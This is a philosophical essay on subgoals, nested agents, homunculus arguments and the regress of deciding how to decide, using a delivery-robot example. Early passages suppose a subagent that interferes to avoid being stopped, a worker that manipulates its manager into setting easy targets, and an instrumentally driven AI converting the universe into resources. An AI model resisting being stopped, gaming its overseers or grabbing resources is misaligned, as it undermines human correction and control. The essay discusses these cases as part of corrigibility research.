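The cable example is a small case of a larger dispute about how processes with subgoals behave. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that an instrumental goal, which matters only because it serves another goal, differs in kind from a terminal goal, which matters for its own sake. Suppose someone cares only about baking a chocolate cake. They don't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while they are out getting cocoa powder, the cocoa is useless. Getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated constraints, such as leaving the oven, eggs and milk intact.

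Their second example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so while baking today's cake he should leave ingredients and tools available for many possible dishes. Other chefs are working too, so he should put the eggs back where they will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any dish. A chef whose terminal goal was this one cake might seize them all, but a chef baking it for the restaurant's sake has reason to keep them available to everyone. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, which in AI safety roughly means a willingness to accept correction and not get in people's way. They suggest building an AI with no terminal goals, so that even its highest goals come with these constraints.

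The opposite view is that a process started for a subgoal will pursue it without limit unless something manages it. Suppose a person wants caffeine and starts a process for getting coffee, but then finds the coffee machine broken and settles for tea. The coffee process should now stop, but if it is an agent that selects actions for their effect on getting coffee, it has a reason to push for a walk to the coffee shop and to interfere with anything that favours tea. On this view, minds have developed ways to manage such processes, including restricted access, reporting, off switches and penalties. However, blocking a few dangerous lines of thought tends to block many useful ones too. The alternative is trust, which means choosing processes whose own values lead them to cooperate.

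Ordinary planning seems to support Wentworth and Lorell. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes, people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know that it has sold out. But in this case, and in the cake example, the same person holds both the subgoal and the goal it serves, and the constraints come from knowing about that further goal. A feudal worker that never receives the task reward doesn't know about the further goal, so it would drive over the cable every time. This suggests that a subgoal loses its constraints when a designer hands it to a separate process, unless the designer includes them in the process's reward.

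One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay raised the related objection that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, so the example shows the effect of shared ends and leaves out the owner who steers the chefs towards them. The commenter agreed that a parent process needs to be able to stop and change the processes it starts, but argued that the important question for AI safety is whether an AI would remain as controllable as a limb once it had become far more powerful than whatever supervised it. The commenter also predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything.

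Someone defending the essay replied that this objection treats subgoals as subagents. An instrumental goal can be an optimisation problem with constraints, and building robots everywhere would break those constraints if it interfered with many other subgoals. The commenter who raised the objection accepted that this was a different idea. A planner can protect its main goal by checking every step against it, but it can also limit each subplan to local, reversible changes, which takes less work when many subplans are under way at once.

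Another commenter suggested that prices could supply the constraints. An AI that controlled too many robots to plan all their movements together could set internal prices for iron ore, robot time and so on, and let each local decision respond to them. The delivery robot could charge its driving routine two points for each per cent of battery it used. A route that saved one minute, worth one point, but used an extra one per cent of battery would then not be worth taking. The price allows for the battery's other uses even though the driving routine has no information about them. A third commenter pointed out that prices may never settle if demand for a good depends on who else has it, as with a handbag that loses its appeal once everyone carries one.

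Critics of the coffee argument deny that people start a little agent whenever they want coffee. On their view, a person has one system for modelling, predicting and planning, and its current goal changes like the top item on a stack. Goals may compete in parallel for this system's attention, but none makes plans against the others. Self-deception looks like a counterexample, since someone trying to save money might feel an urge to buy a pizza quickly, before noticing what it costs. The critics reply that a learned association between pizza and reward can produce this urge without a multi-step plan. That seems sufficient to explain the pizza case, although defenders of the coffee argument suspect that a lot of purposeful computation goes on in the background.

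If the critics are right, stopping a subgoal is usually easy. When the lift breaks, a robot with a goal stack can clear the stack and plan again, and no part of it is still trying to reach the lift. Even a feudal worker would switch targets readily, because it gets no further reward for approaching the old one. But a worker that gave enough weight to later rewards might learn to get the manager to set easy targets. FeUdal Networks allow the worker to discount the future more heavily than the manager, which would weaken this incentive.

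### Building an agent from parts that are not agents

Another proposal is that an agent's main abilities can be divided among separate components. These abilities are having goals, making plans, carrying them out, and knowing the situation ("situational awareness"). Scaffolding passes information between the components.

An office could build its delivery system this way. A job sheet states that a parcel must reach the fifth floor, and a monitoring service reports which lifts are working. A route planner uses both to make a plan, which a motorised trolley follows. The whole system acts to get parcels delivered and adjusts when a lift breaks, so it behaves like an agent. The job sheet, the monitoring service and the trolley are clearly not agents on their own.

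The route planner is harder to classify. While it runs, it has a description of the world, a goal and a search, so it comes close to the structural definition. But it returns only the description of a route, and it would plan a route to the basement just as well. Similarly, Google Maps can find the quickest way to an airport without a stake in whether the traveller gets there.

People already divide agency this way. A company can supply the goal of increasing shareholder value and take formal actions, such as appointing a chief executive, while its board of directors supplies the knowledge and planning. But directors are agents, so the company is weaker evidence than the map for the claim that no component has to be an agent.

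The first of two main doubts about the proposal is that the abilities depend on one another. A capable agent makes plans to improve its own knowledge, such as sending someone to check the lift, and what it needs to know depends on its goals. The abilities could still sit in separate components, but components that developed together may work better than a mixture from different sources. The second doubt is that training may be unable to produce a strong general planner without also giving it goals of its own. Supporters accept this as a practical risk, but point out that planning for a goal can be separated from having it, at least in principle, since people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it.

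### Which pursuers of subgoals have subgoals of their own?

Some agents that pursue subgoals have subgoals of their own. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places sub-managers between the top manager and the workers. Each sub-manager is rewarded for following the goals assigned to it and is responsible for a cluster of nodes below it. Its success depends on what those nodes do, so the goals it gives them serve its own goals.

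The hierarchy ends with the workers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the lowest level as the one that sends actions to the environment, while higher levels work with more abstract descriptions. Some level has to turn the robot's wheels, and a worker can do that without setting targets for anything else. A worker is also part of the robot rather than part of the manager above it, so even a long hierarchy would not produce the regress, in which each agent has to be a proper part of the one before.

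A defender of premise 4 could reply that workers have subgoals that their designers never wrote down. If a chair stands between the robot and its target, a trained worker may head for the gap beside the chair first, and an observer could reasonably say that it was aiming for the gap. In this behavioural sense, a skilled worker can have subgoals, and if there is a gap on either side of the chair, it faces competing plans. But the scores for its next action determine whether it goes left or right, and the softmax function that turns these scores into a choice has no goal of getting through either gap.

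## If every agent contained an agent, where would the regress end?

The chain of agents in a feudal hierarchy ends in a softmax function at the bottom. Counting alone is enough to prove that any such chain in a finite system has to end, whatever "agent" means, so the four premises cannot all be true of a finite agent.

Together, the premises imply that every agent has a proper part that is also an agent. Call the delivery robot *A*₀, the agent inside it *A*₁, the agent inside that *A*₂, and so on. Now count the basic parts of each, which could be transistors and bolts, or atoms. A proper part lacks at least one of the basic parts of the whole, so if |*A*| stands for the number of basic parts in *A*, the number falls at every step:

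|*A*ₖ₊₁| ≤ |*A*ₖ| − 1

If the robot has *N* basic parts, *A*ₖ has at most *N* − *k*, so after *N* steps the agent would have no parts. That is impossible, so the series must end, which contradicts the premises. It would probably end well before *N* steps. A robot weighing 50 kilograms has roughly 10²⁷ atoms, and if each agent had at most half the atoms of the one around it, *A*₉₀ would have less than one atom.

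The proof is shorter without a series. Among the agents in the robot, including the robot itself, at least one has the fewest basic parts. By the premises, that agent contains another with even fewer, which is a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes a similar link between regress and contradiction in an old objection to Plato's theory of Forms. On one version of the theory, large things are large because they share in a Form of largeness, the Form is itself large, and nothing shares in itself. The Form must then share in a second Form, the second in a third, and so on. But the three principles also contradict each other directly, because they imply that the Form of largeness does and does not share in itself. The four premises about agents, by contrast, lead to a contradiction only if there is an agent and it has finitely many parts.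 Some metaphysicians discuss "gunk", matter whose every part has smaller parts, and a robot made of gunk could have an agent inside every agent without running out of parts. Real robots depend on transistors, whose parts cannot compute anything on their own.

### Four ways out

One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny premise 3 and say that a selector need not be an agent, as the five-line loop suggests. Another is to deny premise 2, the claim that a proper part of the system does the selecting. If the whole robot selects, premise 3 implies only that the robot is an agent, and the number of parts doesn't fall.

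Another option is to deny premise 4, that every agent has subgoals, as the blog post *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* does. In the post, complex agents, such as cats and corporations, have several subgoals and trade them off. Simple agents, such as bacteria and thermostats, have one fixed goal, and tools, such as hammers and ribosomes, have none. A complex agent can contain other complex agents, but the nesting eventually ends in simple agents and tools. The blogger wrote the post from memory of another researcher's ideas and warns that it may be wrong. The post also leaves open how a complex agent switches between its subgoals, which is close to the question of what a selector does.

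The remaining way to end the regress is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that a selector is only somewhat less of an agent than the system around it, and to add that below some degree a part no longer needs a selector of its own. Decreasing degrees alone don't end the regress. If the robot had agency of degree 1, its selector 1/2, the selector's selector 1/4 and so on, the degree would never reach zero and the robot would still need infinitely many parts.

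### Harmful and harmless regresses

An endless series is not always a fault in a theory. Hardly anyone objects that every natural number has a successor, because nobody had a reason to think there were only finitely many numbers. A theory on which every event has an earlier cause is harder to accept if the past is finite and there is a shortest time in which anything can happen. The regress of agents is like the regress of events, because we already know robots are finite.

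But some regresses would be harmful even with unlimited parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Anne, who borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Anne ends up with a bag of sugar and nobody has one fewer, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. An explanation can fail in the same way if each step relies on something that only the next step could supply.

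The physicist Szangolies argues that whether a regress is a problem depends on the order in which its steps have to happen. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound goes round repeatedly, but each round is complete before the next begins. If the loudspeaker could make its first sound only after infinitely many rounds, it would never make one. Similarly, a program that always calls itself before producing an output never produces one.

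The robot could have either kind of regress. It might deliver a parcel, then review its choice of route, then review the review, and so on. This would waste time, but the parcel would already have been delivered. In the regress of agents, however, each selector can't choose until the selector inside it has chosen, so no selector can ever choose because there is no innermost one to go first.

Making each inner choice faster doesn't obviously help. If the outermost choice took one second, the next half a second, the next a quarter and so on, the choices would take only two seconds in total, but each would still have to wait for the one inside it. The philosopher Ricki Bliss would distinguish the question of why each choice is made from the question of why there is any choosing at all. The choice inside each one would answer the first question, but the series would not answer the second. If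 we want to know how a system can choose between plans at all, this regress is harmful.

### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an intelligent action must follow an intelligent act of planning. On this view, a chess player moves intelligently because she first considered intelligently which move to make. But people can also consider a move well or badly. If considering it well always required first considering intelligently how to consider, she could never start. Ryle concluded that an action's intelligence lies in how the person carries it out and in her abilities and dispositions, and need not come from a separate act beforehand.

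Ryle's regress is a series of acts, whereas the regress of agents is a series of parts. A finite number of parts therefore doesn't rule out Ryle's regress, because the same part could perform every act. His regress is harmful because each act can happen only after an earlier one. Decision theory has a similar regress, in which agents must decide how to decide.

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, defended the idea that people follow inner instructions, and saw that he had to avoid a version of Ryle's regress. If the instructions for speaking Latin were different from the instructions for speaking Latin well, there would have to be further instructions for speaking Latin well *well*, and so on. Fodor answered that there is only one set of instructions, because someone who speaks Latin well is doing the same thing as someone who speaks it badly, only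 better. In a later book, *The Language of Thought*, he also appealed to computers, which can follow the explicit rules of a program without consulting further rules about how to follow them, because their circuits carry out their basic operations directly.

This reply shows that a system such as the delivery robot can follow explicit plans without starting a regress. It doesn't refute Ryle's argument against the legend, because it too relies on operations that need no earlier act of thought.

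### The little man in the head

A homunculus (Latin for "little man") is an inner agent that a theorist posits to explain an ability of the whole agent, such as seeing or deciding. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* traces the word to an old theory of growth in the Aristotelian tradition, in which an embryo already contains the adult in miniature. The usual objection to homunculi in the mind is that they have the ability they are supposed to explain. If we see because something in the brain looks at a picture there, that inner viewer must itself be able to see.

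Nizami (2017) points out in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that Descartes had already warned against inner viewers. Nizami adds that such a viewer would seem to need eyes to watch the neurons, legs to move between them and a brain to remember what it had seen. Szangolies thinks the mistake is to treat an inner picture as meaningful in itself without saying what it is meaningful to.

Inner choosers raise the same problem. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, describes the psychologists Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory. One component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a "central executive" coordinates the two and separates relevant from irrelevant information. The executive seems to do much of what a reasoning person does. The AI pioneer Allen Newell complained in 1980 that many models still contained the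 little man, renamed the executive.

Fodor thought that a theorist could use a homunculus without making this mistake. In his story of how we tie our shoes, a little man in the head keeps a library. When we want to tie our shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying and reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button with the same words on it, and wheels, levers and hydraulics move the hand. He does the same for each instruction until he reads "end", then puts the book back.

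Figdor takes the story as ridicule of homunculi, but Fodor defends it. He says the instructions provide the explanation, and the little man is a temporary stand-in for abilities that psychologists cannot yet explain. A theorist can also divide the little man's work. In Fodor's expanded version, the little man calls a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers look for signs of a shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand.

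The psychologist Fred Attneave had already argued in 1961 that a theory faces a regress only if its homunculus does everything. One homunculus can contain another, he said, as long as each performs some functions that the next one does not. We could say that the whole robot drives, predicts, scores and compares. An agent inside it predicts, scores and compares, the next one scores and compares, and the last one only compares. This series has to end because the number of jobs keeps falling, as the number of parts did before.

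Nizami rejects this solution, arguing that a homunculus by definition contains others that are just as capable, so Attneave has redefined homunculi without removing them. His definition fits the homunculi in the original objection, but it doesn't show that every inner agent must be like them, which is the point in dispute. Nizami also objects that neurons cannot be inside other neurons. But a small group of neurons can be a proper part of a larger group.

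### Homunculi that get simpler

Dennett and William Lycan turned this idea into a general method, which philosophers call homuncular functionalism. Figdor identifies three conditions that it places on an explanation of a mental ability:

- The parts must do something different from the ability that the theorist wants to explain.
- What the parts do must be simpler than that ability.
- The theorist must explain each part's job in the same way, until the remaining jobs require no intelligence.

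Without the first condition, a theorist could explain how a person chooses by positing a part that chooses. The second rules out explaining memory by imagination and then imagination by memory, since they cannot each be simpler than the other. The third requires the theorist to explain all the intelligence the theory assumes, which Dennett compares to a loan.

Lycan compares a person's parts to a team whose members are more specialised and less talented than the person they make up. In a passage from *Brainstorms* that Nizami quotes, Dennett says that AI programmers divide a problem into tasks, give each task to an imaginary homunculus, and then divide that task among less clever homunculi. Eventually the homunculi only add, subtract or "pick the larger of two numbers when directed to", and a machine can replace them.

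We can break down the delivery robot's choice of route in this way. If the selector includes everything that turns a delivery request into a plan, and the robot keeps a log of its last 100 trips by each route, the selector has three parts.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The log for one route | Number of successful trips and average minutes |
| Scorer | Those two numbers | The first minus the second |
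| Comparator | Two scores | 1 if the first is larger, otherwise 0 |

The lift has succeeded on 90 of its last 100 trips and takes four minutes on average. The predictor gets these numbers by counting the successes and dividing the total minutes by 100. The scorer only has to subtract, so the lift's score is 90 − 4 = 86, which is the same as 100 times the probability of success minus the average minutes. A short program passes the numbers between the parts and keeps the best plan so far.

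Picking the larger number may still look like a small act of judgement. But a computer stores numbers in binary, as rows of ones and zeros, and it can compare them one digit at a time. In binary, the porter's score of 83 is 1010011 and the lift's score of 86 is 1010110. Let *a* be a digit of the porter's score and *b* the matching digit of the lift's. The comparator also keeps two digits of its own. *E* is 1 as long as the scores have been equal so far, and *G* becomes 1 if the porter's score turns out to be greater. At the start *E* is 1 and *G* is 0. The comparator then works from left to right and applies two rules at each digit:

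1. *G* := *G* or (*E* and *a* and not *b*)
2. *E* := *E* and (*a* equals *b*)

| Place value | Porter (*a*) | Lift (*b*) | *G* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores first differ at the digit worth four, where the lift has a 1 and the porter a 0. *E* then drops to 0, so the porter's larger final digit makes no difference. *G* ends at 0, so the robot keeps the lift as its best plan. When the lift is broken and scores only 6 (0000110), the stairs' 74 (1001010) is ahead at the first digit, so *G* becomes 1 and the stairs replace the lift.

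Each "and", "or" and "not" in these rules is a logic gate, a small circuit whose output depends only on its present inputs. An "and" gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A few transistors are enough to make a gate, and a transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. A gate has no plans to choose between and no part that chooses.

The selector as a whole may count as an agent on the structural definition, but none of its three parts does. The regress ends there because no part does the selector's job of choosing between plans; the comparator, for example, only compares numbers.

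### Must the parts be simpler than the whole?

Figdor argues that the ban on giving parts the same abilities as wholes is a mistake. Scientists often explain what a thing does by pointing to parts that do the same thing. A planet rotates partly because the nuclei of its atoms rotate, an example she takes from Elliott Sober, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Such explanations don't define rotation or vibration in general, but they are still informative. Rotation in nuclei isn't mysterious, since we know rotation from spinning tops and have equations for determining when something is rotating.

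Figdor thinks psychology now has similar equations. In one common experiment, people press a key to report whether an unclear image shows a face or a house. According to the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, evidence for each answer builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. The model fits the finding that people make more mistakes when told to hurry. Other researchers later used it to study decisions in fruit flies. Researchers must test whether the model fits each new case, so Figdor thinks part of a brain could turn out to make decisions in the same sense as the person does.

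If Figdor is right, the first two conditions of homuncular functionalism are too strict, and an agent could contain another that was just as capable. But she claims only that parts *can* share the abilities of wholes, whereas premise 3 requires that selectors always do. Her view also doesn't affect the counting proof, which requires the number of parts, not the level of ability, to fall at each step. She accepts that an explanation is incomplete until it describes the mechanism at each level. In a finite system, those descriptions must eventually reach something that is not an agent.

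### Can a part of a brain decide anything?

Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, object to homunculi of every size. They call it a mereological fallacy (from the Greek for "part") to ascribe to a part what makes sense only for the whole. They argue that the whole person thinks, decides and sees, rather than the brain, just as the whole aeroplane flies, rather than its engines. They cite Aristotle, who wrote that to call the soul angry is like saying that the soul weaves or builds. They also cite Wittgenstein, who held that only living human beings and what behaves like them can see or be blind.

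Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, object to applying words such as "see" and "believe" to parts of a creature because these words are tied to what the creature does. An animal that sees can move closer for a better look, search under a hedge or jump away from a predator, but its visual cortex can do none of these things. Bennett and Hacker don't deny all such properties to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. Their objection also doesn't depend on whether a process is mechanical, since flying is entirely mechanical.

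Dennett replied that parts of our brains do things surprisingly similar to guessing, deciding and believing, and that the similarity justifies stretching those words to cover them. A young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without fully understanding what a doctor is. Part of a brain, he said, can likewise sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, notes that in 1969 Dennett still thought it made no sense to identify mental entities with states of the brain. Much later, he came to think that even single neurons might be agents of a kind.

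Bennett and Hacker answer that the child has at least some of the behaviour that goes with belief. She can say that her father is a doctor and point to his office. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she can toddle over to look for it. A piece of brain cannot behave in these ways even a little, so they see no sense in which it sort of believes anything. They also ask what such a belief would explain, and whether it would give the piece of brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

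They treat machines differently. They think it is a mistake to say that a computer literally remembers or calculates, but not a mereological mistake, because the computer is a whole. They would presumably say that neither the delivery robot nor its selector literally decides anything. If "agent" means something that believes and decides, this view gives a quick reason to reject premise 3. The reason is weaker if an agent need only act to bring about a goal, with or without beliefs.

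For the comparator, it doesn't matter whether Dennett or Bennett and Hacker are right, because the two rules for *G* and *E* describe it completely, whether or not we also say that it "decides" which score is larger. Brains are harder because researchers often have a psychological word for what a brain does before they have the rules. Dennett's stretched use of such words is helpful there, much like Fodor's little man, because it labels what still has to be explained, though Bennett and Hacker are right that the label doesn't explain it.

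### What the decomposition explains and what it assumes

Taking the selector apart explains how the robot can choose the lift on a normal day, and another route when the lift fails, even though no part of it understands lifts. Much of the explanation is in how the parts are connected. If an engineer swapped the comparator's two inputs, every part would still work, but the robot would keep the lowest score and take the stairs.

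Comparing numbers doesn't explain what makes them scores for routes. Nizami cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued that even Dennett's stupidest homunculi never quite stop acting for a purpose. Nizami also quotes John Searle's remark that without a homunculus there is only an electronic circuit and no computation. On this view, a circuit compares numbers only because somebody, such as the programmer of an ordinary computer, interprets its voltages as numbers.

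This is partly right. Like the five-line loop, the circuit would work just as well on restaurant ratings, and the robot's makers chose to connect it to a log of deliveries and to subtract one point for each minute. But the voltages would send the robot to the lift even if nobody was there to interpret them. A theory of how a system selects between plans doesn't have to explain how states inside the system come to be about lifts, though a theory of meaning may have to. Szangolies tries to explain this with inner patterns that the environment shapes and that can read themselves.

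The method also assumes that the ability can be divided into simpler ones. We know this is true of the robot, because engineers built it from a predictor, a scorer and a comparator, but for people it is a hypothesis. Drayson describes how psychologists studying working memory have divided its component for sounds into a store and a rehearsal loop, and its visual component into a cache and an "inner scribe". She also describes an alternative on which a person's abilities are complex patterns that emerge from the activity of neurons, without simpler thinkers as intermediate parts. Some philosophers doubt that either approach could account for people's reasons for acting. If the alternative is correct, a person's choice between plans might have no selector smaller than the person, and premise 2 would be the one to give up.

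## Does choosing how to choose start a second regress?

Even if the delivery robot's selector contains no agent, the robot still has to decide how long to think before it acts. Thinking takes time, and the robot loses a point for every minute that passes. It could think about how long to think, but that takes time too, so it would first have to decide how long to spend on that question, and so on. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, calls such questions meta-problems because they are about how to decide rather than what to decide.

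Like Ryle's, this regress is a series of acts, so counting the robot's parts doesn't rule it out, but time limits it. A robot that had to finish an endless series of decisions before moving would never move. If each decision takes twelve seconds, it loses the robot 0.2 points, and 430 decisions would use up the 86 points that the lift is worth.

Robots and people do move, so at some point they follow a procedure that they haven't first decided to follow. Lin (2014) says that we do stop at some finite point in daily life, and that the problem is to explain what would make it rational to stop there. This regress therefore threatens the claim that a system chooses well, but it doesn't imply that the system contains endless agents.

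### The cost of finding the best decision

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) begins with a puzzle that Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, raised in 1967. To comply fully with expected utility theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The obvious repair is to account for the effort of thinking. Let *P* be the original problem and *F*(*P*) the problem of how much effort to spend on *P*. Solving *F*(*P*) also takes effort, which *F*(*P*) leaves out. *F*(*F*(*P*)) includes that effort, but not the effort of solving *F*(*F*(*P*)). Economists who model the effort of thinking usually stop at *F*(*P*) and assume that the agent solves it perfectly. Lipman asks why an agent that chooses its actions imperfectly, because choosing better takes more effort, should choose its procedures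 any better.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, argues that such a regress is harmless if, from some level on, every higher level gives the same decision. His example, adapted from earlier work with Bernard Walliser, is a firm that sets its output according to the wage and hires programmers, at that same wage, to calculate the best output. The first calculation leaves out the programmers' pay. A second calculation includes it, and may give a different answer, but leaves out its own cost.

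Mongin then assumes that a rule costs more to use if it contains more distinct decisions. On this assumption, the regress never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage. The robot could face the same regress. Its best rule might be "lift if it works, porter if not", which contains two decisions. On a day when the lift works, the rule "lift" gives the same result with only one decision, so it is better. But to pick the right one-decision rule each day, the robot needs the second-level rule "if the lift works, use the rule 'lift'; if not, use the rule 'porter'". That rule also contains two decisions, so a third level can improve on it in the same way, and so on.

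One reply is that people can only reason through a few levels, so the higher ones don't matter. Mongin answers that if agents stop optimising at some level, the theory is no longer really a theory of optimisers, and if they go on optimising without knowing it, the economist must still say what the higher levels cost.

He offers his result as an argument rather than a theorem, and it depends on its assumptions, particularly that the same wage affects the cost at every level. Without that assumption, the regress could behave quite differently. He also points out that an agent can avoid the problem with a cruder routine, optimising up to some level and then always keeping the rule it has. This ends the regress there, though it may be very inefficient.

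### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman asks instead whether the list of things an agent could do, including all the ways it could think about what to do, ever stops growing. Suppose a person can take $100, or take a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number, so in principle they have all the information they need, but they can't tell at a glance whether it is prime. Lipman models this as uncertainty about the state of the world, allows some of the states to be logically impossible, and treats computation as a way of ruling states out.

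He builds the list of options in levels:

1. *D*₀ contains the actions, here taking the $100 or the gamble. *S*₀ contains the states that the person thinks possible, such as "the number is prime".
2. *D*₁ adds every procedure that computes something about *S*₀ before ending in an action, such as testing the number on a calculator and then choosing.
3. These procedures bring new uncertainty, *S*₁, such as whether the calculator can handle 500 digits.
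4. *D*₂ adds procedures that deal with *S*₁ as well, such as reading a book about algorithms first. These bring more uncertainty, and the construction continues.

The regress stops if the construction reaches a fixed point. This is a set of options *D* and a set of states *S* such that *D* includes every available way of reducing the uncertainty in *S*, and *S* covers all the uncertainty about the options in *D*. In symbols, *D* = *D*(*S*), where *D*(*S*) is the set of all procedures the agent can build from computations about *S*.

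Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on may not be enough. A procedure could first compute something about *S*₀, then something that depends on *S*₁, then something that depends on *S*₂, and so on without end. Because it uses every level, it doesn't belong to any one of them, so combining all the finite levels still leaves it out. Lipman therefore adds another level after all the finite ones and continues from there, numbering the levels with transfinite ordinals. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point.

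The proof needs a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels a single computation can use. Without that limit, every yes-or-no question about the states would have a computation that answers it, so there would be at least one procedure for every subset of *S*. A set always has more subsets than members, so *S* would have too few states to cover the uncertainty about all these procedures.

The finite levels are enough under stricter conditions. Each computation must have finitely many possible results and draw on finitely many levels, and the number of steps must have a finite bound. A robot with finite memory and a battery that runs down plausibly meets these conditions.

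The theorem shows that economists can consistently assume that an agent with limited powers picks the procedure it considers best, if they fully describe how the agent sees its options. It doesn't show that the agent's view is accurate, and no procedure in the model can remove all uncertainty about itself. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point. Most importantly, the economist building the model, not the agent, works through the levels of choosing how to choose, so the person with the 500-digit number might never think beyond the calculator.

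Lipman separates evaluating options from choosing one, so his agent can pick whatever looks best without any computation. A machine needs a mechanism even for picking, such as the five-line loop that compares scores. The theorem assumes this step without explaining it, but it doesn't require the mechanism to be an agent.

Lipman's result is compatible with Mongin's because Lipman asks whether the agent's options run out, while Mongin asks whether the best rule at one level is still best when judged from the next.

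### When is more thinking worth it?

In AI research, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave an influential rule for when to stop thinking. In the summary in *Cognitive Friction* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use software tools, the rule tells an agent to keep computing only until the cost outweighs the expected improvement in its decision. Researchers call this net benefit the value of computation:

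value of computation = expected score of the plan chosen afterwards − expected score of the plan chosen now − cost

The rule also works for gathering information. The lift's 0.90 chance of success includes a 10 per cent chance that it is out of order, in which case the lift plan scores only 6. Suppose the robot can spend one minute, and so one point, checking whether the lift works. There are two possible results:

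| Result of the check | Probability | Best plan | Score before the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift works | 0.9 | Lift | 94.9 |
| Lift out of order | 0.1 | Porter | 83 |

The lift scores 94.9 when it works because its chance of success is then about 0.99 rather than 0.90. With the check, the robot expects 0.9 × 94.9 + 0.1 × 83 = 93.7 points, compared with 86 if it heads for the lift without checking. The check only matters when the lift is broken, so the gain can also be calculated as 0.1 × (83 − 6) = 7.7. Subtracting one point for the time leaves 6.7, so the robot makes the check.

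Suppose the lift passes the first check, but there is still a 1 per cent chance of a fault that this check can't detect. A second check would reveal the fault but, like the first, would lose the robot a point. Its expected gain is only 0.01 × (83 − 6) = 0.77 points, so the robot skips it and takes the lift.

The penalty for thinking can also change while the agent thinks. *Cognitive Friction* adds penalties that grow with delay and network congestion. If the queue at the porter's desk grew by two minutes during the first check, the porter would score 81 instead of 83, and the gain from the check would be 0.1 × (81 − 6) = 7.5.

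But something has to decide to run this calculation, which also takes time. If it takes twelve seconds, the robot loses 0.2 points in learning that the first check is worth making. It would need another calculation to find out whether that knowledge is worth 0.2 points.

Choosing the best series of computations is also hard. Ten different checks can be done in more than three million orders. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved hardness results for three kinds of problem that most real metareasoning systems (systems that reason about their own reasoning) would face. A robot that tried to choose its checks perfectly might therefore need more time to choose them than to choose a route.

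### Choosing the program instead

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this problem by looking for the best program rather than the best deliberation for each decision. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian read this as a demand to find the best deliberation for each decision, and finding it may take so long that no program can meet the demand. They evaluate programs instead because designers control programs, and programs produce both the thinking and the actions.

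An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better in its environment. In simplified notation, the best program is

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run

where *V* is how well the machine performs in environment *E* when it runs *l*, and "argmax" means the program that makes *V* largest. The time that a program spends thinking is already part of its performance, so there is no separate cost to add.

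Suppose the chance of a broken lift is 10 per cent on half of the robot's days and 1 per cent on the other half, when an engineer has just serviced it. The robot can read the day's figure from a service log. The first check is worth 6.7 points on the riskier days and −0.23 on the safer ones. Four programs would then do as follows, compared with never checking:

| Program | Average gain per delivery |
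|---|---|
| Never check | 0 |
| Always check | 3.24 |
| Calculate the value of a check every time | 3.15 |
| Check if the chance of a fault is above 1.3 per cent | 3.35 |

The program that calculates every time always makes the right choice about checking, but it scores lower than the one that always checks because each calculation takes 0.2 points off its score. The last program does best because its makers did the calculation in advance. A check takes off one point and saves 77 if the lift is broken, so it is worth making when the chance of a fault is above 1/77, or about 1.3 per cent. The robot only has to compare two numbers, which takes almost no time. It doesn't decide whether to use this rule, and it doesn't need to represent the reason for it.

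This ends the series of decisions, but it can look strange in a single case. If the makers had only the first three programs to choose from, the best robot would check the lift on safe days, even though each of those checks loses 0.23 points on average. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) discusses the regress alongside a puzzle of this kind, in which it seems rational for a limited agent to do something irrational. Two common strategies it describes for dealing with both are to weaken the standards of rationality and to judge an action by the deliberation that led to it. Bounded optimality is closer to the second, but it judges the whole program by its results.

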